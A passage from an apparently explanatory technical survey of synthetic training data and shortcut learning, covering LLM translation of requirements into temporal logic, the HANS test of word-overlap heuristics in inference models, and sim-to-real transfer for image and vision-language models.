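In the requirement about averaging angles, GPT-4o made the trigger and both exit conditions preconditions. Ma and colleagues call this flattening, because the formula no longer separates what starts the averaging from what ends it. Another requirement is that in a certain mode the output "will be set" to one of four calculations. GPT-4o's formula required this immediately, while the experts used F ("eventually") because the system may need time to choose. The sentence doesn't mention a delay, so a translator has to know something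 about the system to get this right.

To prevent flattening, Ma and colleagues built Req2LTL, which splits the task in two. It prompts a model to break the requirement into a tree, from the overall scope down to single propositions. A fixed program then turns the tree into a formula, much as the AM-Parser's program assembles a logical form. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 65.2% without the tree to 88.4%. When GPT-4o had to build the whole tree in one go, it scored 58.9%. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones would probably need less help.

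Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested six newer models on 15 requirements from public software documents. The models received two worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning for the task, so narrow training cannot explain their mistakes. Each model translated each requirement five times, and about three quarters of the 450 formulas were correct. The researchers counted only two syntax errors, so a grammar constraint would have fixed almost none of the mistakes.

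They had also rated the difficulty of each requirement. The ratings were a poor guide to the results:

| Requirement | Rated difficulty | Correct formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Retry after a failed setup until one of several things happens | Hard | 100% |
| A rule with many propositions | Hard | 87% |
| Several connected logical parts | Very hard | 83% |
| Only the caller may talk, and others may only listen | Hard | 27% |
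| Manual override is allowed except under two conditions | Medium | 17% |

Phrases such as "if", "then" and "until" correspond closely to LTL operators, so even a long requirement can be easy to translate if it states its structure openly. Permissions are harder. For the override requirement, a typical wrong formula was

G((selected ∧ ¬EMCON ∧ ¬HERO) → X permitted),

where "selected" refers to a control mode, and EMCON and HERO are the two conditions. When either condition is active, the left side is false and the formula holds whether or not the system permits an override. To forbid it, the formula would need a part such as G((EMCON ∨ HERO) → ¬permitted).

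The faulty formula has the same form as the exception reading of "unless". That form works for a duty because an exception lifts the duty, as when an officer waves a driver on and the driver no longer has to stop. But an exception to a permission is a prohibition, and a formula that leaves the exceptional case open omits that prohibition. Similarly, many formulas for the requirement about calls covered either the caller or the listeners but not both.

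These percentages are rough because they come from only 15 requirements, and they don't show that deeper nesting is harmless. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) found that current models become less accurate as randomly generated formulas become more deeply nested.

### Definitions and questions to the author

Decomposition helps with misplaced operators, but a model can still choose the wrong propositions. Newcomb and Ochoa counted 29 badly formulated propositions and suggested defining propositions in advance. Quansah and Bonnah's results support this, since their system's accuracy fell from 27.8% to 19.3% when they withheld the definitions.

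A list of definitions can also be incomplete. Saha and colleagues used a language model to compile 352 propositions for the Virginia driving laws. One law describes several kinds of aggressive driving, such as speeding and following too closely, but the list had a single proposition for all of them. The resulting formula was therefore G(¬aggressive_driving), which a tester cannot use to check each kind separately.

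Some requirements are too ambiguous or incomplete to translate without their author's help. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports that no version of its system reproduced the expected formula for a benchmark requirement containing the words "if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover". Ma and colleagues also attribute Req2LTL's 13 remaining errors to ambiguity or missing context. In one, the model translated "as soon as possible" as F, while the experts wanted X. Engineers who could see and edit the trees corrected all 13 errors within ten minutes.

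Users who can't read LTL need another way to check a formula. Bayat and colleagues' system translates the formula back into English with fixed rules and asks the user to confirm the translation before it builds a controller. Fixed rules are safer here than free paraphrasing by a language model. The researchers reviewed the model-written paraphrases in their benchmark that no tested model had translated correctly. They rewrote 29.3% of all the paraphrases in the benchmark, which raised average scores by 9 to 11 points.

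Translating a formula back into English can repeat the original ambiguity, but a concrete sequence of events avoids this. Saha and colleagues' system generates several formulas for a requirement and computes short sequences that some of them allow and others forbid. Language models then judge which sequences fit the requirement, and the system revises the formulas accordingly. For 89 of 106 driving laws, human reviewers agreed that a sequence forbidden by the final formula broke the law. This check is limited because it covers only one sequence per law. The system could also ask whoever wrote a requirement about such sequences. For the pump, it would ask whether the pump may stop when the alarm does, even if nobody has pressed the button.

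## Inference models that learned word overlap instead of sentence structure

A parser writes out the structure of a sentence, so its mistakes about structure are visible, whereas a classifier outputs only a label and can often pick the right one without using the structure. Models did this in *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the *premise*, makes another, the *hypothesis*, true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral).

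A standard training set for the task, MNLI, has 392,702 pairs. Crowd workers received a premise and wrote hypotheses to go with it. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) gives an example of each label:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Finally she turned back to him. | She turned to him. | Entailment |
| You outwitted me. | You have never outwitted me. | Contradiction |
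| okay well i live in Carrollton | I have a house in Carrollton. | Neutral |

In the first pair, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) counted the MNLI pairs with this property. The premise entails the hypothesis in 2,158 of them and does not in 261, so a model that answers "entailment" whenever the overlap is complete would be right on 89% of these pairs. Overlap is therefore a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. The correlation probably arose because reusing the premise's words is the easiest way to write a sentence that follows from it.

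The 261 exceptions are weaker evidence against the shortcut than they look. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis leaves out, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these with a second shortcut, by answering "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis drops a negation. That leaves 128 pairs, or about one in 3,000, that neither shortcut handles.

Such data also contains shortcuts other than word overlap. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) trained a small model on SNLI, a similar dataset, without the premises. The model still got 61.6% of the labels right, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. With both sentences, it scored 89.4%.

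As with the parsers, a test set of the same kind as the training data does not reveal the problem, but swapping a subject and an object does. "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor" contain the same words, but the first does not entail the second, so a model that relies only on word overlap must get the pair wrong.

### A test on which the shortcut fails

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS around three shortcuts, which they call heuristics. Each is a special case of the one above it (↛ means "does not entail"):

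| Heuristic | What the premise supposedly entails | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. ↛ The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. ↛ The actor danced. |
| Constituent | Any complete clause or phrase within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. ↛ The artist slept. |

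For each heuristic, HANS has five templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. A program filled each template with 1,000 different sets of words, which made 30,000 sentence pairs. The people in the sentences have roles such as doctor, lawyer and actor and can all plausibly pay or visit one another, so a model can't reject a hypothesis for being implausible. Every verb occurs at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions. HANS has only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", and the second covers both "neutral" and "contradiction". Half the pairs are entailments, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%.

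After fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. Its accuracy on HANS depended almost entirely on whether the heuristic gave the right answer:

| Heuristic | Heuristic right (entailment) | Heuristic wrong (non-entailment) |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

On subject-object swaps, BERT scored 0%. Three older types of network, trained on MNLI without BERT's pretraining, never exceeded 11% in the right-hand column.

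HANS is also harder for people than MNLI. Crowd workers got 76% of a HANS sample right, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, while three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. The crowd workers' accuracy was nearly the same on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%), so difficulty alone would not explain BERT's lopsided scores.

### Adding examples like those in the test

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to MNLI and retrained BERT. It scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy stayed about the same (84.4%, compared with 84.1%). BERT was therefore capable of making all these distinctions, and the gap came from the training data.

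To check whether BERT had just memorised the templates, the researchers withheld six of the 30 kinds of pair from training and tested BERT on those six. They did this five times, withholding each kind once. Accuracy rose sharply on some withheld kinds, such as subject-object swaps, where it went from 0% to 100%. Averaged over all the withheld kinds, accuracy on non-entailment rose from 12% to 56%, but accuracy on entailment fell from 97% to 73%, so overall accuracy rose only from 55% to 64%.

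BERT had partly replaced the word-overlap shortcut with new ones. "The clerk was helped by the judge" entails "The judge helped the clerk" but not "The clerk helped the judge". When the added data contained only one of these two kinds of passive pair, BERT scored 0% on the other, apparently because it had learned one label for all passives.

The added pairs also helped on a test by other researchers, in which paired sentences compare animals and objects using the same words in a different order. Accuracy on non-entailment rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. McCoy and colleagues suspect that long sentences improved less because most HANS sentences are short.

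### Editing a few hundred sentences

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, tried much smaller additions to the training set that did not come from the HANS templates. A program created new pairs by taking sentences from MNLI and either swapping the subject and object or making the sentence passive. The researchers added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs. The largest addition is 0.3% of the size of MNLI.

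They formed the pairs in two ways. For example, one MNLI pair has the premise "There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection" and the hypothesis "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos". Swapping subject and object in the hypothesis gives "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". The program can pair this new sentence with either the original premise or the original hypothesis. In the second case, the two sentences have almost the same words, so only word order can account for the label.

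Accuracy on MNLI stayed at about 84% whatever they added. The table gives accuracy on the parts of HANS where each heuristic is wrong:

| Added pairs | Lexical overlap, 101 added | 405 added | 1,215 added | Subsequence, 1,215 added | Constituent, 1,215 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 28% | 28% | 5% | 13% |
| Swap, paired with its source sentence | 46% | 71% | 73% | 23% | 18% |
| Passive, paired with its source sentence | 41% | 43% | 31% | 7% | 17% |
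| Both, paired with their source sentences | 32% | 64% | 71% | 28% | 22% |
| Swap, paired with the original premise | 7% | 40% | 44% | 12% | 12% |
| Passive, paired with the original premise | 23% | 35% | 54% | 9% | 15% |
| Both, paired with the original premise | 42% | 25% | 36% | 4% | 12% |
| Words in random order, random label | 26% | 19% | 35% | 6% | 14% |

The top row averages 100 training runs, which is why it differs from the 16%, 4% and 16% above. Most of the other rows average only five, and HANS scores vary a lot between runs, so the smaller differences are unreliable. The swaps in the second row, which had 15 runs for each size, clearly helped. About 400 swaps were enough, and tripling that number added almost nothing.

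The passive pairs worked less well. Min and colleagues suggest that the word "by" signals the passive, so BERT may have learned to check word order only when "by" is present. The random pairs, which tested whether any disruption of word order would help, made no clear difference.

Adding 1,215 swaps also lowered accuracy from 96% to 77% on lexical-overlap pairs where overlap gives the right answer, and the overall HANS score rose only from 57% to 62%. Min and colleagues also list results for other methods, including one that reached 74% by giving extra weight to difficult training pairs. But they wanted to learn why BERT fails, and making small additions to the data while leaving everything else unchanged is a cleaner experiment for that.

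### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

BERT might fail on HANS because it never learned the necessary grammar in pretraining, which Min and colleagues call the *Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis*. Alternatively, it may have learned the grammar but not apply it, because almost no MNLI examples required it to. They call this the *Missed Connection Hypothesis*.

The two explanations predict different results. If BERT lacks the knowledge, it should need many examples of each construction, and learning one should not help with others. If BERT has the knowledge, a few examples of one construction should improve its performance on several. The next table shows how adding 1,215 swaps affected BERT's performance on different constructions. The middle column has pairs where the heuristic is wrong, and the last column has similar pairs where it is right. The sentences are invented examples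 of each type.

| Pair where the heuristic is wrong | Accuracy on such pairs | Accuracy on entailed counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk thanked the judge. ↛ The judge thanked the clerk. | 19% → 100% | – |
| The clerk behind the judge saw the poet. ↛ The poet saw the judge. | 41% → 89% | 100% → 86% |
| The clerk called the judge who the poet saw. ↛ The judge called the poet. | 33% → 83% | 99% → 89% |
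| The clerk saw the judge and the poet. ↛ The judge saw the poet. | 45% → 81% | 83% → 66% |
| The clerk was helped by the judge. ↛ The clerk helped the judge. | 1% → 13% | 100% → 67% |
| The clerk near the judge shouted. ↛ The judge shouted. | 12% → 23% | 100% → 79% |
| The clerk said that the judge saw the poet. ↛ The judge saw the poet. | 17% → 22% | 99% → 97% |
| The clerk left, or the judge saw the poet. ↛ The judge saw the poet. | 1% → 3% | 100% → 99% |

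The second and third rows are the best evidence that BERT had knowledge it wasn't using. None of the added pairs were designed to teach prepositional phrases or relative clauses, yet BERT now gets more than 80% right in both columns. If it had only become more likely to answer "non-entailment", the last column would have fallen about as much as the middle one rose.

Passives show the opposite pattern. BERT labels 87% of the false passive pairs "entailment" but only 67% of the true ones, which is less accurate than guessing. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT may not have learned passives well during pretraining.

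Another possible reason is that BERT may have learned that swapping two nouns changes the meaning, because every added pair swaps two nouns and has the label "non-entailment". For passives, this rule gives exactly the wrong answers, because the nouns do swap places in a true pair ("The clerk was helped by the judge", "The judge helped the clerk"). But the rule can't explain the whole improvement, because BERT also improved by 50 points on the examples with "who" and by 36 points on those with "and", where the nouns in the false hypothesis are in the same order as in the premise.

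The last two rows barely changed. The examples in those rows depend on how "said" and "or" affect whether a clause is true, which a model can't learn from swapped subjects and objects. Developers who edit examples this way therefore need some idea of which kinds of structure the model is ignoring.

### Whether synthetic data strengthens the shortcut

People wrote the hypotheses in MNLI, and their habits created the shortcut. A model that learns from their sentences and then writes training data might exaggerate the same habits. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested this with Llama-2-7B:

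1. They fine-tuned several copies as classifiers, on between 0 and 391,722 MNLI pairs.
2. They fine-tuned another copy on MNLI to write new pairs for a given label. It produced about 1.8 million, which they did not filter for quality.
3. They trained the classifiers further on 18,020, 36,040 or 73,080 of these synthetic pairs, or on the same number of original ones.

They expected the synthetic pairs to raise accuracy on MNLI and lower it on HANS. This pattern appeared only in the classifier that started with 20,000 pairs. The classifier that started with the full training set also lost accuracy on HANS, but the loss did not grow steadily with the amount of synthetic data. In most settings, the original pairs did raise HANS accuracy more, or lower it less, than the synthetic ones.

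A control experiment suggests that the test could have detected a strong effect. The researchers selected synthetic pairs so that every entailment pair had complete word overlap and no other pair did. After training on this set, the model's accuracy on the pairs with misleading overlap fell towards zero.

The counts help explain why the unselected data did less harm. Overlap is complete in 1.5% of the synthetic pairs and 0.6% of the original ones, so the generator overused the premise's words. But among pairs with complete overlap, 92% of the synthetic ones were labelled "entailment", compared with 90% of the originals. The generator had made MNLI's correlation between overlap and entailment only slightly stronger. This may not hold for a generator that works from a short prompt instead of hundreds of thousands of real pairs, and Zhang and Pavlick caution that other biases could behave differently.

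### What newer models score

Larger models that fine-tune on MNLI still pick up the shortcut, though less strongly than BERT. Models that receive only a prompt do better on HANS:

| Model | Use of MNLI | MNLI | HANS overall | HANS non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned on a small part | 92.0% | 69.6% | 39.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fine-tuned on a small part | 92.8% | 72.2% | 45.1% |
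| GPT-4 | None (prompted) | 85.6% | 90% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | None (prompted) | 91% | 82% | – |

The first two rows come from *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The GPT-4 scores are averages of results in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which reused part of HANS. The GPT-4o scores are from *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025). The comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the prompted models are also much larger. HANS has been public since 2019, so newer models may have trained on it. Current models probably score higher than GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

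Small models still score close to 50% on HANS. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, trained two models with 71 and 494 million parameters to imitate larger ones on MNLI. Both scored 82% on MNLI and 52% on HANS. Adding five paraphrases of every training pair raised the 71-million-parameter model's HANS score to 61%, but the other's only to 53%. When training also gave more weight to pairs that the larger model answered consistently, increasing the number of training pairs from 5,000 to 50,000 raised the HANS scores to 68% and 66%. It isn't clear why more data helped so much, since a random sample of 50,000 MNLI pairs would include only about 33 that contradict the overlap shortcut.

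Developers can also change the training objective. Gao and colleagues trained on each pair alone, after a statement of the right principle, and after a statement of a misleading one. They rewarded the correct label in the first two cases and slightly penalised it in the third. Accuracy on non-entailment rose from 39.2% to 47.5% for Llama and from 45.1% to 50.3% for Qwen. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a system that searches a dataset for shortcuts and then trains BERT to rely on them less. BERT's accuracy on misleading overlap pairs rose from 10% to 54%, but the standard deviation across three training runs was 19 points.

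A few examples in a prompt can make a model rely on the shortcut without any fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues gave models three random MNLI pairs before each question. Llama 2 70B's average accuracy on the non-entailment pairs in HANS fell from 43% to 3%, and GPT-3.5's fell from 61% to 24%, while GPT-4's rose slightly. Llama still scored 58% on ordinary MNLI pairs, the same as before, so it was not simply answering "entailment" every time. Three random pairs are unlikely to include one with complete word overlap, so the prompt probably triggered a shortcut that Llama had already learned.

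GPT-4 had trouble with a shortcut based on negation rather than word overlap. Its accuracy on MNLI fell from 85.6% to 54.3% when the researchers added a true but irrelevant statement containing a negation, such as "and green is not red", to each hypothesis.

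## Image and vision-language models trained on generated pictures

Models can learn misleading shortcuts from computer-generated pictures, just as they learned to rely on word overlap in short sentence pairs. A 3D simulator records the position of every object it places, so its labels are correct by construction, like those of a template grammar. But its scenes resemble one another in ways that real scenes don't. If the simulated table is always grey, for example, a network can learn to locate objects by finding whatever isn't grey, which fails on a wooden table.

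*Domain randomisation* is an early remedy. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used it to train networks that locate simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, on a table. For every training picture, a program chose new random values for:

- the textures of the objects, table, floor and robot (a plain colour, a gradient or a checkerboard);
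- the positions of the objects, and up to ten irrelevant objects as clutter;
- the number, position and shininess of the lights;
- the position, angle and field of view of the camera;
- the visual noise.

The networks were trained on generated pictures that looked nothing like photographs. On 480 real webcam images, they still located objects with an average error of about 1.5 cm, which was accurate enough for a robot to grasp objects in clutter.

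Randomisation makes many shortcuts useless. A colour that changes at random carries no information about where the object is, so the network has to rely on shape, which stays the same. Randomisation also widens the range of training pictures, and Tobin and colleagues hypothesised that with enough variation, the real world would look to the model like one more variation. This worked only in part, as the error on simulated pictures was 0.3 to 0.5 cm, about a third or less of the error on real ones.

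Randomisation protects only against differences that the developers thought to vary, and which differences matter most depends on the task. *AffordSim* (2026) tested models trained in simulation on a real robot that had to put a banana on a plate. The best model succeeded in 50% of trials with full randomisation, 40% without varied lighting, 30% without varied backgrounds and 10% without varied object positions. Each figure comes from only ten trials, but *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also found that viewpoint and spatial layout matter more than appearance. In *VLK* (2026), which tested a simulated walking robot under varied light and camera positions, lighting mattered more. Randomising only the lighting raised the robot's success rate from 41% to 87%, while randomising only the camera raised it to 48%.

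Training on realistic pictures can work better than training on randomised ones. *RoboRender* (2026) describes a system that uses a video model to make simulated training scenes photorealistic. Robots trained this way succeeded in 71% of real-world attempts, about 3.6 times the rate with ordinary domain randomisation and 7.1 times the rate with plain simulation. Only robots trained on the photorealistic scenes ever succeeded at tasks that involve opening something, which demand more visual precision.

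### Better-looking pictures and worse classifiers

A text-to-image model can produce training pictures from a prompt alone, without a 3D model of the scene. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, tested thirteen such generators released between 2022 and 2025. They chose 200 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and had each generator make 500 pictures per category from the category's name. They then trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the 100,000 pictures. The table shows accuracy in percent on real photographs and on new pictures from the same generator:

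| Source of the training pictures | Real test images | Synthetic test images |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4 | 92.6 |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| Lumina 2.0 (2025) | 24.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9 | 97.9 |

The top row shows the upper limit. The oldest generator was the best source of training data and one of the newest was the worst, though the decline wasn't perfectly steady, since two versions of Stable Diffusion from 2023 gave only 30.5%. The same trend appeared when the researchers trained models to detect objects or mark their outlines.

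The high scores in the last column show that the classifiers learned their training data well, but the newer generators' pictures are too alike. Developers have worked to make generators follow prompts and produce attractive images, and a newer model given only a category's name tends to put one clear, typical example in the centre, often against a plain or blurred background. Training sets made this way contain few animals that are half hidden or at the edge of the frame.

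Adamkiewicz and colleagues compared generated pictures with real ones using two measures. *Density* counts how many generated pictures lie close to real ones, and *coverage* is the share of real pictures with at least one generated picture nearby. Many of the poor generators had high density and low coverage, so their pictures were realistic but represented only a small part of the real range. Classifiers trained on real photographs recognised the generated pictures fairly well, so wrong labels or unrecognisable objects are unlikely to be the main cause of the poor results.

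Generated images are also weak in fine detail. The researchers trained some classifiers on depth maps, which keep shapes but remove colour and texture, and others that could use only 9-by-9-pixel patches, which contain texture but almost no shape. The gap between real and synthetic training data was much narrower with depth maps than with patches. One cause is that these generators work on a compressed version of the image and then expand it. To isolate this step, the researchers compressed and expanded real photographs with the component that Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses for this, then trained on the results. Accuracy on real images fell from 73.0% to 70.5%, so compression explains little of the overall gap. But when they kept only the fine detail of the images, accuracy fell from 51.6% to 37.6%.

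Longer prompts make the generated images more varied. When a language model described each real training photograph in two or three sentences and the generators worked from these captions, coverage rose and the classifiers improved, though the images' texture hardly did. But this method needs the real photographs that the synthetic ones are supposed to replace, and Adamkiewicz and colleagues call it a best case.

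*Understanding Trade-offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (Trabucco, Wani and colleagues, 2025) found a similar dependence on variety in object detection. The detectors were trained on an equal mix of real and generated pictures. When the generator's captions and outlines came only from the few real training images, captions usually worked better without outlines. When both came from a larger and more varied set of real images, adding outlines worked better, and detection scores were on average 34% higher than with the real training images alone. That comparison overstates the generator's contribution, because the larger set also supplied information that the detector trained only on the few real images never received.

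The photorealistic robot videos don't contradict these results. The simulator in that system still seems to determine what happens in a scene, and the video model mainly changes how the scene looks. A text-to-image model given only a category's name has to supply the variety among images as well as their appearance.

### When low error on synthetic data guarantees low error on real data

Odunlami and colleagues proved how much a low error on synthetic data can guarantee about error on real data. Let Q be the distribution of synthetic inputs and P the distribution of real ones, and assume that the correct labelling is the same for both. For a yes-or-no classifier h, err_P(h) is the share of real inputs it gets wrong, and err_Q(h) is the share of synthetic ones. Even the best possible classifier, y*, may make errors, because some inputs are ambiguous.

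The favourable case is that the synthetic data covers everything. The density ratio w(x) = P(x) / Q(x) then has some upper limit C. Let K(x) measure how far the model's predicted probabilities for an input are from the true ones (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The proof takes two steps:

1. The average of K over real inputs equals the average of w × K over synthetic inputs, so it is at most C times the average of K over synthetic inputs.
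2. The model's excess error, meaning its error beyond that of y*, is at most the square root of twice the average of K.

Together these give

err_P(h) − err_P(y*) ≤ √(2C × average of K over synthetic inputs).

As the number of training examples n grows, the average on the right shrinks towards a floor set by what the model can express, at a rate of about 1/√n. The bound for real inputs shrinks at the same rate as the bound for synthetic ones, but with a larger constant. If C is 4, the bound is twice as large. When the floor is zero, the bound shrinks only with the fourth root of n, so offsetting that factor of two takes 16 times as many examples. Odunlami and colleagues recommend much larger training sets for synthetic data than for real data, though bounds like this one usually overstate how many examples are needed.

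The guarantee disappears for real inputs that the synthetic data doesn't cover. If the two distributions have no inputs in common and the model class is flexible enough, then for any small ε it contains a classifier h with

err_Q(h) ≤ err_Q(y*) + ε and err_P(h) ≥ 1 − err_P(y*) − ε.

This classifier, h, is almost perfect on synthetic inputs and almost as bad as possible on real ones. If the synthetic data covers part of the real distribution, h is still almost as bad as possible on the rest. More synthetic data can't reveal the problem, because h differs from the best classifier only on inputs that the generator never produces.

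It does not help either if the two distributions are very close. Closeness is usually measured by the *Wasserstein distance*, which is how far, on average, the synthetic inputs must be moved to match the real ones. Suppose that a generator is perfect except that the top-left pixel always has an even brightness value, while in real photographs the value is always odd. The distance is tiny, because each image needs only a one-step change to that pixel, which nobody could see. But a classifier could use the pixel to answer correctly on every synthetic image and wrongly on every real one.

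Such a classifier has to change its answer abruptly between nearly identical pictures. A *Lipschitz condition* forbids this by limiting how fast the model's score can change. Let f(x) be the score, which is positive for "yes" and negative for "no", and let it change by at most L_f per unit of distance between inputs. Let f*(x) be the score that corresponds to the true probabilities, with a limit of L*. If the model is right about a synthetic input x, it is also right about every input closer than

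r(x) = min(|f(x)| / L_f, |f*(x)| / L*).

For example, if f(x) is 2 and L_f is 4, the model's answer can't change within 0.5 of x. If f*(x) is 3 and L* is 10, the correct answer can't change within 0.3 of x. The model is therefore right about every input within 0.3 of x. Balls drawn this way around all the synthetic inputs that the model classifies correctly form a safe region, and the model's excess error on real inputs is at most the probability that a real input falls outside it. This holds even if no real input is identical to a synthetic one.

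The condition is difficult to use in practice because developers generally don't know L*, which is a property of the world, and a strict limit on L_f can prevent the model from fitting the data at all.

### A classifier built to fail and ninety ordinary ones

Odunlami and colleagues then tested whether the unfavourable case occurs with modern generators. They took 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, had a vision-language model caption each one, and used the captions to make 32,200 counterparts with four generators, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.2. A network learned to tell the real pictures from the generated ones almost perfectly. This suggests that the two distributions overlap very little, though it doesn't prove that they are completely separate.

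The classifier from the theorem was built by training a network on synthetic pictures with correct labels and real pictures with inverted labels. In the most extreme case, its error rate was 0.5% on synthetic pictures and 99.25% on real ones, so testing it only on synthetic pictures would not have revealed the failure.

Ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a model, since creating this one required inverted labels. Odunlami and colleagues also trained 90 networks of 14 types in the normal way on synthetic pictures alone. Networks with lower error on synthetic pictures tended to have lower error on real ones. The correlation was strongest for pictures from Qwen-Image, where synthetic error accounted for 92% of the variation in real error (r² = 0.92). The theorems don't explain this correlation, which the researchers attribute to the tendencies of neural networks themselves.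 They leave open why typical results are so much better than the worst case.

The correlation holds among networks trained on pictures from the same generator. Adamkiewicz and colleagues' results suggest the reverse across generators, because Qwen-Image gave a far higher synthetic score than Stable Diffusion 1.5 but a far lower real one. A developer could therefore use synthetic test scores as a rough guide when choosing between two networks, but the scores would be misleading for choosing between generators. Even when choosing networks, the developer still needs some real test images, because a strong correlation doesn't determine the size of the real error.

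### Coloured shapes and cowpea plants

The classifiers in these experiments learned mostly or entirely from generated pictures. A *vision-language model*, which takes pictures and text as input and writes text, has learned from a great many real photographs before fine-tuning, so it may only need to learn a specific skill from generated pictures.

Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains*, fine-tuned five models to state where an object is in a picture. Each training picture contains one coloured shape, such as a red plus sign, on a black background. The question asks where it is, and the answer is one of nine positions, from "top left" to "bottom right". The 1,296 training examples cover colours, shapes, sizes and positions evenly. The researchers tested the models on photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, with questions such as "Where is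 the person?". The table shows accuracy in percent on the photographs:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | 1,296 synthetic pictures | 1,296 balanced photographs | About 161,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30 | 43 | 67 | 0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45 | 65 | 64 | 26 |
| Molmo | 37 | 58 | 45 | 6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 39 | 60 | 61 | 20 |
| CLIP | 22 | 22 | 36 | 36 |

The first four models gained 13 to 21 points, which is a large improvement from training on such simple pictures, and most of it came from the first 130 examples. CLIP, an older model that matches pictures with captions instead of writing text, learned the synthetic task perfectly but did not improve on photographs.

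Rizzoli and colleagues emphasise that training on synthetic pictures worked better than training on the full set of photographs. That comparison is weak because training on the full set seems to have gone wrong. Afterwards, LLaVA-NeXT produced empty answers and Molmo produced invalid ones. The researchers had used the same settings as for the small synthetic set. The photographs in the fourth column are a fairer comparison because they match the synthetic set in number and also cover the positions evenly. Compared with these photographs, synthetic pictures worked about as well for two models, better for Molmo and much worse for LLaVA-NeXT.

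More complex scenes helped some models but not others. COCO photographs contain seven objects on average, so the researchers added three or five irrelevant shapes to each synthetic picture. Three shapes raised LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on photographs from 42% to 54%, and five raised Molmo's from 57% to 65%. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 65% to 60% with either three or five shapes, and Qwen2-VL's fell by four percentage points with five.

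Fine-tuning on simulated plants gave the opposite result. Yun, Uyehara and colleagues (2026), in *Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations*, wanted models to look at a drone picture of a cowpea plot and write the settings with which a plant simulator could recreate it. These include the age and number of the plants, the position of the sun and the amount of chlorophyll in the leaves. The researchers fine-tuned two models, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters and Qwen3.5 with 27 billion, on simulated plots and their settings. The table gives the average error before and after fine-tuning:

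| Setting | Gemma, simulated plots | Gemma, real plots | Qwen, real plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the plants (days) | 11.4 → 10.4 | 8.7 → 10.8 | 9.3 → 22.2 |
| Number of plants | 10.0 → 9.1 | 2.7 → 2.8 | 3.0 → 2.9 |
| Height of the sun (degrees) | 18.0 → 21.1 | 7.4 → 8.8 | 10.6 → 14.2 |
| Direction of the sun (degrees) | 64.5 → 63.2 | 8.6 → 14.6 | 14.5 → 12.7 |
| Chlorophyll (µg/cm²) | 5.2 → 4.3 | 11.8 → 19.0 | 10.9 → 37.6 |

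Yun and colleagues also scored each setting in two other ways. By their count, Gemma improved on 12 of 15 measures for simulated plots but on only one of 15 for real plots. Qwen got worse on most measures for both kinds of plot, so distribution shift can't fully explain its decline. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning damaged abilities the model already had.

The two tasks differ in how much the label depends on the simulator. The top-left corner is the same place in a drawing and a photograph, so the rule linking picture to answer is the same for both. In the simulated images, the link between leaf colour and chlorophyll depends on how the simulator models leaves, light and cameras. If that model is slightly off, the same shade of green corresponds to a different chlorophyll level in a real picture, and training on more simulated plots would only reinforce the error. The simulator randomised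 the sun's position but used default settings for plant growth and shape, so it probably missed some of the variation in real fields.

Even a few real examples helped much more than simulated ones. Gemma's average percentage error on real plots was 32.4% without fine-tuning or examples. Three simulated examples in the prompt raised it to 45.4%, while three real ones lowered it to 19.4%. The pattern was the same for Qwen.

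### How fine-tuning can distort what a model already knows

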